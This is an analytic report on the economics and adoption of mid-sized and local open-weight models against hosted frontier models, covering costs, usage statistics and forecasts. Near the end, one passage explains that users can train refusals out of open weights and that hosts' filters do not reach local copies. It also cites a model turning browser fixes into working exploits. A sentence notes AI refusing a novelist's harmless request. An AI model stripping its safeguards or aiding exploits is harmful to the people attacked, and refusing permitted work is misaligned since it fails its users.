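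| Model | Points behind GPT-6 Astra | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0 | about $0.49 (estimated) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | $3.53 |

The estimate for GPT-6.2 Sol is 15% of Astra's $3.26 per task, or about $0.49. It is uncertain because the $3.26 comes from the September version of the index, and the tasks have changed since. However, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost as much as Qwen3.8-27B only if Astra's cost per task exceeded $23 on the current version.

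This is partly because OpenAI discounts cached input by 95%, to $0.10 per million tokens for Sol, the same as Alibaba appears to charge for Qwen. With the blend of tokens described above, Sol's average price is about three times Qwen's. If the estimate of $0.49 is right, Sol must complete a task with about a twentieth as many tokens as Qwen.

In November, OpenAI's models made up most of what Artificial Analysis calls the cost-per-task frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's made up the rest. A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. No Alibaba or DeepSeek model was on it, so customers who rented one could get an equal or better score for less elsewhere, despite its low price per token.

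The frontier uses cloud prices, so it doesn't settle the matter for someone with a card at home. A 500-watt card running for 28 minutes uses less than 4 cents of electricity, and even if it took twice as long as Alibaba's service, the cost would be about 7 cents. That is far less than $0.49. The trouble is that many of the attempts fail, and someone has to check them:

cost per finished task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

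Suppose checking each attempt takes five minutes of a person's time, worth $2.50. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the set of hard command-line tasks, Qwen3.8-27B succeeds 5.6% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59.1%. If those tasks cost about as much as the average index task, each success would cost $46 with the local model and $10 with Astra. On easy work that the local model and GPT-6.2 Sol both get right 90% of the time, each success would cost $2.86 with the local model and $3.32 with Sol. The local model saves little in that case because most of the cost is the person's time.

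Users can spend less time waiting for long outputs by choosing a different model or setting. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while Gemma 4 31B wrote 39 million and scored only 3 points lower. At 50 tokens a second, Qwen's run would take 23 days and Gemma's nine. Turning reasoning off cut Gemma's output to 7.1 million tokens and its score from 39 to 32. Long outputs delay cloud users less than home users because a provider can work on many tasks at once.

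### Falling prices

Buying a graphics card saves money only while hosted models stay expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. They combined historical token prices with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks to calculate the cost of running each benchmark in full. They then estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed between April 2024 and October 2025 among models that offered the best performance for the money.

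The cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The best-performing models on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, became cheaper much faster (31-fold a year) than the weakest (1.7-fold). The estimate for software engineering rests on only 19 models and is so uncertain that the cost may not have changed.

Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms on prices from the effects of competition and cheaper chips. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute a threefold fall in prices each year to better algorithms.

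Prices have recently fallen at least as fast. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost eleven weeks after Astra's release. A flagship's price includes a premium that soon disappears, so the prices of ordinary models probably fall more slowly.

If the price of hosted models that perform as well as Qwen3.8-27B started at $3.00 and fell fivefold each year, it would drop below the home user's electricity cost of $0.42 in about 15 months. By then, a $2,500 card that had run nonstop would have saved only about $1,700.

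That is too pessimistic, because the owner can also download better models. If home users get the full threefold gain from better algorithms, the cloud's relative price falls by a factor of only 1.7 a year (5 ÷ 3). The card then needs to run for about eleven hours a day, instead of five, to pay for itself in three years. If cloud prices fall tenfold a year, the card never pays for itself.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose despite lower prices, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Customers who always move to the newest model may likewise save little.

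### Are cloud prices subsidised?

Some advocates of local AI expect cloud prices to rise because investors are covering part of the cost. tombedor.dev's *Is the Future of AI Local?* compares the situation to Uber's early years of cheap rides. It cites OpenAI's projected loss of $14 billion in 2026 and an estimate by Cursor, a coding-tool company, that a $200-a-month Claude subscription can consume up to $5,000 of computing. Goedecke disagrees, arguing that models are fairly cheap to run.

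OpenAI's overall loss is weak evidence that it sells tokens below cost, because a company can profit on each request and still lose money on training new models and hiring researchers. The estimate for Claude is more relevant, but it describes the heaviest use of a flat-rate plan. Anthropic could lose money on those subscribers and recover it from others who use far less than they pay for. Heavy users probably do get a bargain. They are also the people most likely to make steady use of a graphics card at home, so tighter usage limits could push some of them towards local models.

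There is less reason to think that companies sell hosted open models below cost. Ten of them offer Qwen3.8-27B, and most have little to gain from losing money on another company's model. A rough calculation also suggests that Alibaba's price leaves room for profit. If a B200 costs $5 an hour to rent and generates 2,050 tokens a second, half the ceiling of 4,100, a million output tokens cost about $0.68 to produce. That is less than a quarter of what Alibaba charges.

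Cloud prices would have to rise a long way before most individuals would save money by running a model locally. Someone who uses a $2,500 card for two hours a day over three years pays about $6.76 per million tokens, including electricity. To match that, Alibaba's output price would have to more than double, and the median output price for small open models would have to rise about 22-fold. If OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices sharply, customers could switch to a hosted open model without buying hardware, so companies that host open models would probably gain more than sellers of graphics cards.

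## What people and organisations actually use

Use of open-weight models grew very fast in 2026, and they now process most of the tokens on two large platforms that route requests to AI models. All of those tokens were processed in data centres, and most seem to have gone to models too big for a workstation. Nobody has a good count of what people run on their own machines.

### The 100-trillion-token study

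The most detailed record is still the OpenRouter study that Aubakirova and colleagues published in December 2025. OpenRouter logs which model answers each request, how many tokens go in and out, and the customer's billing country. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), analysed logs covering over 100 trillion tokens, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They never saw the text itself. To identify the subjects of requests, they relied on a Google classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of the traffic.

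Over the year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and other open-weight models 13.7%. Aubakirova and colleagues put the combined share at about a third by late 2025 and described roughly 30% as an equilibrium. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data scraped from the same platform but reported that the open share stayed below 30% and had declined since August.

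The study's best-known finding is that "medium is the new small" among open-weight models. Those with under 15 billion parameters lost share even though developers kept releasing new ones. Models with 15 to 70 billion parameters had hardly any users until Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then helped make this a busy category.

It is easy to read too much into the slogan, because the shares are percentages of open-weight traffic, which was a minority of all traffic, and large models also gained. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the year, or 43% of the total for the ten most-used developers of open models. Its main models then had about 670 billion parameters. However, the study counts gpt-oss-120b as large, so some of the growth in "large" models came from mid-sized ones.

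About 52% of open-weight tokens went to roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters. Programming came second. Across all models, programming grew from 11% of tokens to more than half during 2025, and Anthropic received over 60% of spending on programming for most of that time. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models close to the frontier, while people used much less capable models for roleplay and translation, so a model can be heavily used without being near the frontier.

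### What a router misses

Mozilla.ai objects that the finding about small models leaves out local use. In *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, it suggests that people run these models on their own computers, through free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, for translation, summaries and processing their own files.

Aubakirova and colleagues also list business use and closed internal systems among the things their data leave out, and call their results indicative.

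Mozilla.ai's objection is sound about the amount of use, but it explains the decline less well. Small models were just as easy to run at home at the start of the year as at the end. For local use to explain small models' falling share, people would have had to move them off the router during the year, and Mozilla.ai doesn't say how many did. The router also misses medium models run on gaming cards, so the bias affects both sizes.

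### Open-weight use in late 2026

OpenRouter has since grown, processing 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is about twice the study's entire dataset. Chinese models accounted for at least 111 trillion of that week's tokens.

The open-weight share rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026). This is a weak source, an AI-written summary of a company announcement, but *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives a similar share, 69.1%, for a mid-year snapshot. So the 30% equilibrium lasted a few months at most.

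Agents seem to have driven much of the rise. OpenRouter's chief operating officer told Dataconomy that Chinese open-weight models are especially common in agent workflows at American companies. An agent rereads its instructions and files at each step, so one customer running agents heavily can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

The totals also depend heavily on a few models. In early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. That was more than the other nine models in the top ten combined, even after a 28% fall from the week before. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its volume in the same week. Nvidia's model, in ninth place, was free.

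Mid-sized models account for much less of this traffic. Qwen4 35B A3B, the best of them, processed 501 billion tokens in its first few days, less than 1% of the leader's weekly total. Doubling that to allow for a full week would still leave it under 2%. In late July, gpt-oss-120b processed about 71 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter and Gemma 4 26B processed 50 billion, compared with 495 billion for GLM-5.2 and 200 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. By then gpt-oss-120b was a year old and had newer rivals, so it evidently did its users' work well enough.

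Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly figures. The table combines the figures in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with the December share from Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026) and the August share from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

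| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | – |

Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. It leaves out Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, which make most of the popular mid-sized models. The figures therefore understate open-weight use in general and barely measure the use of mid-sized models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, processed nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July.

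In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending but handled only 30% of tokens, and it received more than 80% of spending on coding agents. Customers used open-weight models for a lot of cheap work but still paid Anthropic for the work they valued most. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June, but only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran one in production.

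Ramp, which handles spending for American businesses, found that frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of that work may have gone to cheap proprietary models rather than open ones. On Vercel's gateway, GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI added in July.

Both routers are small compared with the companies that host open models directly. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that one such host, Fireworks, announced that it serves over 40 trillion tokens a day through models its customers have customised. That part of its business alone is bigger than all of OpenRouter, the platform behind most of the published statistics, which handles 210 trillion tokens a week, or 30 trillion a day. Lambert nonetheless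 calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The Fireworks figure is the company's own, and he has not seen Amazon or Microsoft publish how much of their hosting business comes from open-weight models.

### Counting local use

Download counts are the closest thing to a record of local use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers specialise in quantizing (compressing) and repackaging other people's models. This may reflect a lot of home use, since people whose computers have limited memory most need compressed models.

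Download counts are a poor guide to use. A single download may come from someone who deletes the model after ten minutes, a hobbyist who runs it on a laptop every day for a year, or a company that uses it to serve a million customers. A cloud server may also download the same file each time it starts up.

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models have become normal among developers, but the 79% includes those who call a hosted copy of a model such as Kimi K3 as well as those who run models on their own hardware.

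A rough calculation suggests that local AI could be popular and still be a small part of the world's inference. If a million people each put a million tokens a day through a model at home, which is about 37 agent steps of average length, they would process a trillion tokens a day, or about 3% of OpenRouter's volume. Ten million such people would reach a third of it. It is not known how many people use local models this much.

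### Why cheaper models did not win sooner

In 2025, open models were much cheaper than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet most customers did not use them. Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to estimate the financial cost of this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. On OpenRouter, closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, and their average price was about six times that of open models.

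For each closed model, the two economists looked for an open model that was cheaper and had a higher score. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for picking the replacement: the best score, the lowest price, or the best value. Switching would have cut customers' spending by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimate of the whole market for 2025:

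0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion in possible savings.

Nagle and Yue extrapolate from OpenRouter, whose revenue was about $182 million a year, to a market almost 200 times larger, and they describe their market figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. They suspect that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to switch models, in which case other customers would be missing even larger savings.

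Their choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. The four benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, LMArena and LiveCodeBench, use exam questions, people's votes and short programming problems. None requires a long task with tools, although programming accounted for over half of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of the year. Open models look closest to the frontier on benchmarks like these four. Some customers who appeared to be overpaying were probably buying reliability the benchmarks did not measure.

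Nagle and Yue note that customers could also have saved some of the $24.8 billion by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. They calculated how much more users of open models would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The extra cost was only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because Google and others sell cheap small models too.

Nagle and Yue list several reasons why customers stay with closed models, though their data cannot separate the effects of these reasons. Some are sensible, such as having spent months fitting prompts and software to one model, or wanting a large supplier that can be held responsible if something goes wrong. Others are mistaken. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle describes a fear that using an open model makes private data public. He and Yue also met people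 who believed that foreign agents could intercept queries to a foreign model even when it ran on the company's own servers.

Two estimates of price sensitivity suggest that customers choose a model first and then look for a cheaper seller. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the same model and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% more use. Neither study cleanly isolates the effect of price, but the difference between the estimates is large. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms using several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them.

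The surge in 2026 partly tests these explanations. Open models' share of OpenRouter more than doubled in a year, so habit and misunderstanding can't have been very strong barriers. Quality seems to have mattered at the expensive end. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for the entire rise in open-weight spending on Vercel's gateway in July, though they cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Cheaper open models had been available for months, but customers had spent little on them.

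### Why organisations choose open or local models

Most of the reasons companies give for using open-weight models don't require them to own hardware. Gillin interviewed executives who mainly wanted to stop paying frontier prices for easy work. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building tool, compared this to "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev said that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on business tasks, citing a benchmark that DevRev created. A rented mid-sized model would meet either company's needs.

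Customisation doesn't require local hardware either. A company that has a model's weights can train it further on its own documents or past decisions, without depending on what the original developer allows. The 40 trillion tokens a day at Fireworks suggest that many companies want customised models and are content to have someone else run them.

Privacy is a better argument for local or on-premises use. A company that uses a hosted open model still sends its confidential records to another company. If it runs the model on its own servers, as Nagle says, the data never leave. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models under a licence designed to keep recordings with the communities that supplied them, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are small specialised models rather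 than rivals to Claude, but a law firm could want a local language model for privacy, and a ship's crew could want one that works without a connection.

Some organisations also want predictable costs. The owner of a server pays about the same whatever happens to cloud prices, which can rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold on August 16, according to Mozilla. Anyone renting an open model can look for another host after such an increase, so again much of the protection comes from having open weights, and owning the hardware adds the rest.

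Staff skills count against running a model in-house. Mozilla asked developers about the challenges of using open models.

| Challenge | Developers naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

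Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies were better than smaller ones at getting closed models into production, but not open ones. Mozilla attributed this to poor tools rather than small budgets or weak models. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in this explanation, but its data offer some support. Developers who had abandoned open models were more likely to mention operational problems than those still using them, while complaints about cost and compliance were about equally common in both groups.

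### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Losing access to a model used to be a theoretical concern for most customers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn.

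The suspension of Fable 5 did not deter buyers overall on Vercel's gateway. Daily use returned to its earlier level as soon as the model came back, and the model accounted for 13.2% of July's spending. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before the suspension, which Vercel presents as the work returning with different customers. But the figure doesn't show that the early customers left, because a model sold for three days in June and all of July would have mostly new customers anyway.

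An open-weight model would have partly protected a customer from this kind of order, because no one can switch off a copy that is already on a company's own server. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, by the head of an AI insurance business, calls this an "exit right" from dependence on a few suppliers. However, a company that needed Fable 5's abilities could not have replaced it with an open model. The best one at the time was more than 10 points behind it on Epoch's index, and any that fit on a workstation were even further behind. For many customers, an older Claude model or a competitor's model would have been an easier substitute.

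The benefit is greater for routine work, where a weaker model will do and a 19-day interruption would be expensive. A company can get this benefit without running everything locally, by using a hosted model day to day and keeping a tested open model ready. Renting the open model from one of several hosts would protect against the failure of any single supplier. If a government ordered all the hosts to stop, only a copy on the company's own hardware would still work.

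Laws can restrict open models too. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. A ban could not delete the files people already had, but it could stop hosts from offering a model and make it risky for a business to keep using its copy.

### What the user takes over

A company that runs its own model must secure the server, decide who may use the model, update the software that runs it, and test each new version before relying on it. If the company handles medical or financial records, it must also prove that the system meets the relevant rules. Closed providers sell much of this ready-made. Mozilla mentions independent security audits, compliance with US health-privacy law, and agreements not to keep customer data.

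Keeping data in-house prevents a supplier from leaking it, but the company can still leak it itself. A carelessly configured server can expose more than a well-run cloud service. Popular repackaged models add another risk, since the user has to trust whoever compressed the file as well as whoever trained the model.

Nagle and Yue suggest that some customers pay for closed models partly because an established provider offers legal recourse. Downloaded models usually come without that recourse, so if the model gives a customer dangerous advice, the company that deployed it will probably have to answer for it alone.

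Providers also can no longer prevent misuse once people have the weights. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and ban users. If someone finds a way around its safeguards, it can fix the problem for everyone at once. A developer of open weights can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot update or recall their copies. Companies that host open models can add their own filters, but these don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves.

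Many users want fewer restrictions for harmless reasons. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplay is so common on open models partly because these models have lighter content filters. A novelist, for example, may reasonably object to software that refuses to write a murder scene. But people writing malware can take advantage of fewer restrictions too. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. The model has open weights, so Z.ai would achieve little by closing an abuser's account if the abuser could run the model elsewhere.

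The most dangerous open models currently need expensive servers, which limits how many people can run them without a hosting company's supervision. Mid-sized models are less capable, but anyone with a good gaming PC can run one unobserved. If mid-sized models stay about seven months behind the frontier, developers and governments have about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a proprietary model. They may have longer for abilities that depend on long technical tasks, where mid-sized models are weakest.

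## Will mid-sized models become the dominant tier?

People who predict that mid-sized or local models will dominate rarely define "dominate". It could mean having the most users, answering the most requests, processing the most tokens, earning the most money or doing the most valuable work. Different models currently lead on different measures.

Light proprietary models probably have the most users. Most people use AI through free chatbots, which often run on "mini" versions of the frontier models, as the blogger solresol points out. Cheap open-weight models process the most tokens on the big routing platforms, but Anthropic received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in July. Economic value is the hardest to measure, because one correct answer to a difficult problem may be worth more than a million routine ones.

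Tokens and spending can diverge widely. According to *Model release exhaustion*, a post on Tomasz Tunguz's site, the mix of models that OpenRouter's customers used in August 2026 cost about $0.50 per million tokens, against $20 for Claude Fable 5. If models at $0.50 processed 90% of all tokens and Fable 5 processed the other 10%, Fable would still receive 82% of the money:

(0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.50) ≈ 0.82.

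A forecast about mid-sized models can therefore be right about tokens but wrong about spending. Even if it correctly predicts how widely the models are used, it can overestimate local use if most people rent them in the cloud.

### Parity, prices and "good enough"

In a post on tombedor.dev, Bedor makes a broad case for local models, arguing that open developers have matched every frontier model except GPT-4 within six months. Bedor also argues that cloud companies are losing money and may have to raise prices, which would push routine work to small specialised models. Bedor sees Apple as betting on this shift, since it spends little on data centres and sells laptops that can hold larger and larger models.

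The post's own data weaken the argument. Of the six frontier models it lists, three took longer than six months to match: about nine months for GPT-3.5, 16 for GPT-4 and seven for GPT-4o. Five of the six matches came from open models with at least 405 billion parameters, which no laptop can hold.

Bedor also calculates that the largest usable model on a MacBook Pro grew from 15 billion parameters in 2020 to 135 billion in 2026, but the 2020 laptop had 16 GB of memory and the 2026 one has 128 GB. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* shows that Apple's top laptop chips have supported a maximum of 128 GB since November 2023. Bedor counts a model as usable if it writes at least 8 tokens a second. That is fast enough for chat, but at that speed a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens would take 21 minutes to begin its answer.

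Models have improved much more than laptops. ailocal's *The Hardware Stood Still* reports that the top score on one index among open models that fit on Apple's top laptop rose from 10 to 47 in two years. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue described this as more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years. The comparison means little, because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 20. Frontier models also improved over those two years, so the rise doesn't show how much laptop models caught up.

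The point about prices is even weaker, because customers could avoid higher prices by renting an open model instead of buying hardware. Bedor's example of a specialised model is a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that reportedly matched GPT-4o at 2% of the cost, but both models run in OpenAI's data centres.

In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) expects local models to become good enough to help with most tasks, whether or not they catch up with frontier models. (The post is dated June 2025 but discusses models from April 2026.) Raffel's example is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a MacBook Pro. Artificial Analysis placed it near Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been one of the best models available about six months earlier.

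Raffel would go further and train a separate model for each person, matched to their writing style and tastes. If employers could use that model only by working with its owner, the owner would be more valuable to them. A hosting company could run such a model too, so this is a better argument for open weights than for local hardware.

Raffel admits that local models are still hard to set up. The user has to choose a model, a quantized version of it and the software to run it, while a cloud chatbot needs only a browser. Apple or Microsoft could remove that obstacle by building a model into the operating system. Most of the world's computer users might then use local AI without having chosen it, which would make it dominant by number of users but possibly not by any other measure.

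### The repetitive steps of agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that a small model fine-tuned for an agent's routine tasks would do them well enough. An agent asks its model to do the same few things repeatedly, such as sorting a request into a category, extracting data from a document, or calling a tool in an exact format, and these use only a small part of what a large general model can do. The paper also argues that the small model would make fewer formatting mistakes because it would have learned only one format.

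The paper explains how a company could switch:

1. Record the requests that its agent sends to the large model, and remove private data.
2. Group similar requests to find the tasks that recur.
3. Choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
4. Send those tasks to the small models, keep the large one for open-ended conversation and hard reasoning, and retrain from time to time.

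Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. This range roughly matches the ratio of the parameter counts, so the estimate applies to dense models. Most large open models are now mixtures of experts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, uses only 13 billion of its parameters for each token, so it does less than twice as much arithmetic as a dense 7-billion-parameter model. A provider can also lower the cost of each request by batching requests from thousands of customers.

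The paper concedes much of this. Keeping a server busy is harder with one specialised model than with a general one that everybody uses, and companies often forget to count the cost of maintenance staff. The paper says the "jury is still out" on whether economies of scale cancel the savings, and it does not predict when small models might take over.

The 2025 paper "Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small, so its argument may favour models below the mid-sized range. If a 4-billion-parameter model can extract the data from an invoice, a company has no reason to use one with 27 billion for that job.

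Some companies work roughly as the paper recommends. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings on Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. The models run on US providers' servers, so this is a success for customised open models but not for local ones.

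Airbnb's assistant also uses few tokens. Even if each interaction took 10,000 tokens, it would process 0.8 billion a day, about 0.003% of OpenRouter's volume. Many thousands of companies could adopt such assistants before their combined traffic rivalled that of coding agents.

### Fable 5 on an ordinary laptop

*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, a June 2026 post by Pateder, projects that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on a basic laptop with 16 GB of memory by early 2029. It measures that level by version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It assumes that open models trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, in line with Epoch AI's average, and that models small enough for a laptop trail by more. The projection does not account for improvements in laptops.

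The densing law's doubling time of 3.5 months allows a rough check. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored about the same as Fable 5 on the index. By Bedor's formula, a 16 GB laptop can hold a model of about 17 billion parameters. The wait is then

months = 3.5 × log₂(Kimi K3's size ÷ 17 billion).

The law gives 26 months, or September 2028, using Kimi K3's full 2.8 trillion parameters, and 17 months, or the end of 2027, using its effective size of about 540 billion by the geometric-mean rule. The law is unreliable for particular pairs of models, so either date could be wrong by many months, but both are earlier than Pateder's.

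Past lags also suggest an earlier date. The longest recent lag for models that fit on a gaming card is about a year. If laptop models took twice that long, they would reach Fable 5's score in June 2028.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait. solresol puts gaming cards 14 to 28 months behind the frontier and expects a single card to run a model like Anthropic's Mythos in 2028 or 2029. solresol also expects ordinary office computers to run a model as capable as Fable 5 in late 2029. These estimates add up several delays, some of which solresol admits are guesses. AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) reports Ahmad Osman's forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, which he called conservative. On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August 2026, more than a year before Osman's date.

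Judged by the tests of June 2026, Pateder's date looks achievable and perhaps too late. But the laptop model may not be able to do everything Fable 5 could, because models with equal scores on one set of tests can score very differently on another. When Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests, Qwen3.8-27B lost twice as many points as Claude Fable 5.1. Pateder allows for this by adding 6 to 12 months before the laptop model matches Fable 5 in real use, which moves the date to between mid-2029 and early 2030.

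Mid-sized models will probably take longer to catch up on factual recall, because it has hardly improved at a given model size. A 17-billion-parameter model will almost certainly need web search to compete.

Extrapolating one index can also fail outright, as it did when Dborin extended a trend line that had open models catching up on December 3, 2026. Pateder's forecast is safer because it only requires small models to keep improving, not to narrow the gap with the frontier.

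### Will people settle for an older model?

Goedecke thinks few people will want Fable 5 by early 2029, when it will be more than two and a half years old. In a year, he writes, a laptop might run something as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, but by then its owner will find that too weak. He argues that almost everyone uses the strongest model they can afford, and that as models improve, people give them harder problems and lose patience when the models get stuck. Hardly anyone would now choose GPT-4, which amazed people in 2023.

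In Pateder's experience, by contrast, Fable 5 answered everyday questions about cooking, fitness and cars no better than earlier Claude models did, and it was no better at ordering a burrito bowl. When a cheaper model already does a task as well as it can be done, a stronger one brings no benefit.

Usage data support different answers for different kinds of work. *Model release exhaustion* reports that in August, the average token on OpenRouter went to a model that scored about 23% below the best one available. It cautions that these data omit traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where frontier use is concentrated. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers stay closer to the frontier than other users do.

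Goedecke's claim that people use the strongest model *in their price range* is hard to refute, because someone who picks a $0.30 model may have a $0.30 budget or may not need anything better. A better test is what people do when prices fall. Pateder is right about those who keep the same quality and pay less, while Goedecke is right about those who keep paying the same and move to a better model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose as prices fell, which suggests that developers, at least, offered more capable and expensive models as fast as the old ones became cheap.

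Goedecke says he could be wrong if governments ban AI data centres, if very large models stop improving while small ones continue to improve, or if a 30-billion-parameter model becomes good enough for everything short of the hardest research. He thinks the last is unlikely because, in his view, models that do frontier mathematics are still worse than he is at reorganising a large codebase. His argument is most convincing for that kind of work and has little bearing on simple tasks such as planning dinner.

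### Lambert's three classes

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models himself, also expects them to stay behind closed ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that by far the most likely outcome is for the best open models to trail by six to nine months. His estimate is longer than Epoch AI's four months because he distrusts public benchmarks, which he thinks open developers tune for more than closed developers do. To lead, open models would need a fundamental advance, such as a way to merge expert models that different groups have trained, or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training.

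In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from his newsletter, Lambert predicts that models will split into three classes:

- **Closed frontier models** will do the hardest professional work and run the best coding agents.
- **Open frontier models** will be large models that compete for the same work. They will fall short on much of it but do well on the rest, including some valuable coding.
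- **Small open models** will do narrow, repetitive jobs inside larger systems, often as tools that a closed model calls. Lambert thinks they could be 10 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the best closed models.

Mid-sized models don't fit neatly into any of these. Lambert thinks models around the size of gpt-oss-120b offer the best balance of quality and price for local use, and discusses them with the open frontier. But he thinks developers neglect the market for still smaller models. He wants these to be "brain-numbingly boring and specific" and excellent at one to three tasks, and complains that their developers compete on general benchmarks instead. If he is right, users could choose frontier models for hard tasks and specialised models for easy ones, even when a good general-purpose 27-billion-parameter model is available.

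Lambert made a series of bets in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Some can already be compared with events.

| Lambert's bet | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closed models will dominate as assistants for people whose problems keep changing | Supportive: Anthropic received over 80% of spending on coding agents on Vercel's gateway in July |
| Open models will gain share in repetitive automation | Supportive: their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year, largely through agents |
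| Chinese developers will have funding trouble from late 2026, which will affect their models three to nine months later | Too early to judge |
| American developers will slowly regain ground in the use of open models from early 2027 | Not yet due |
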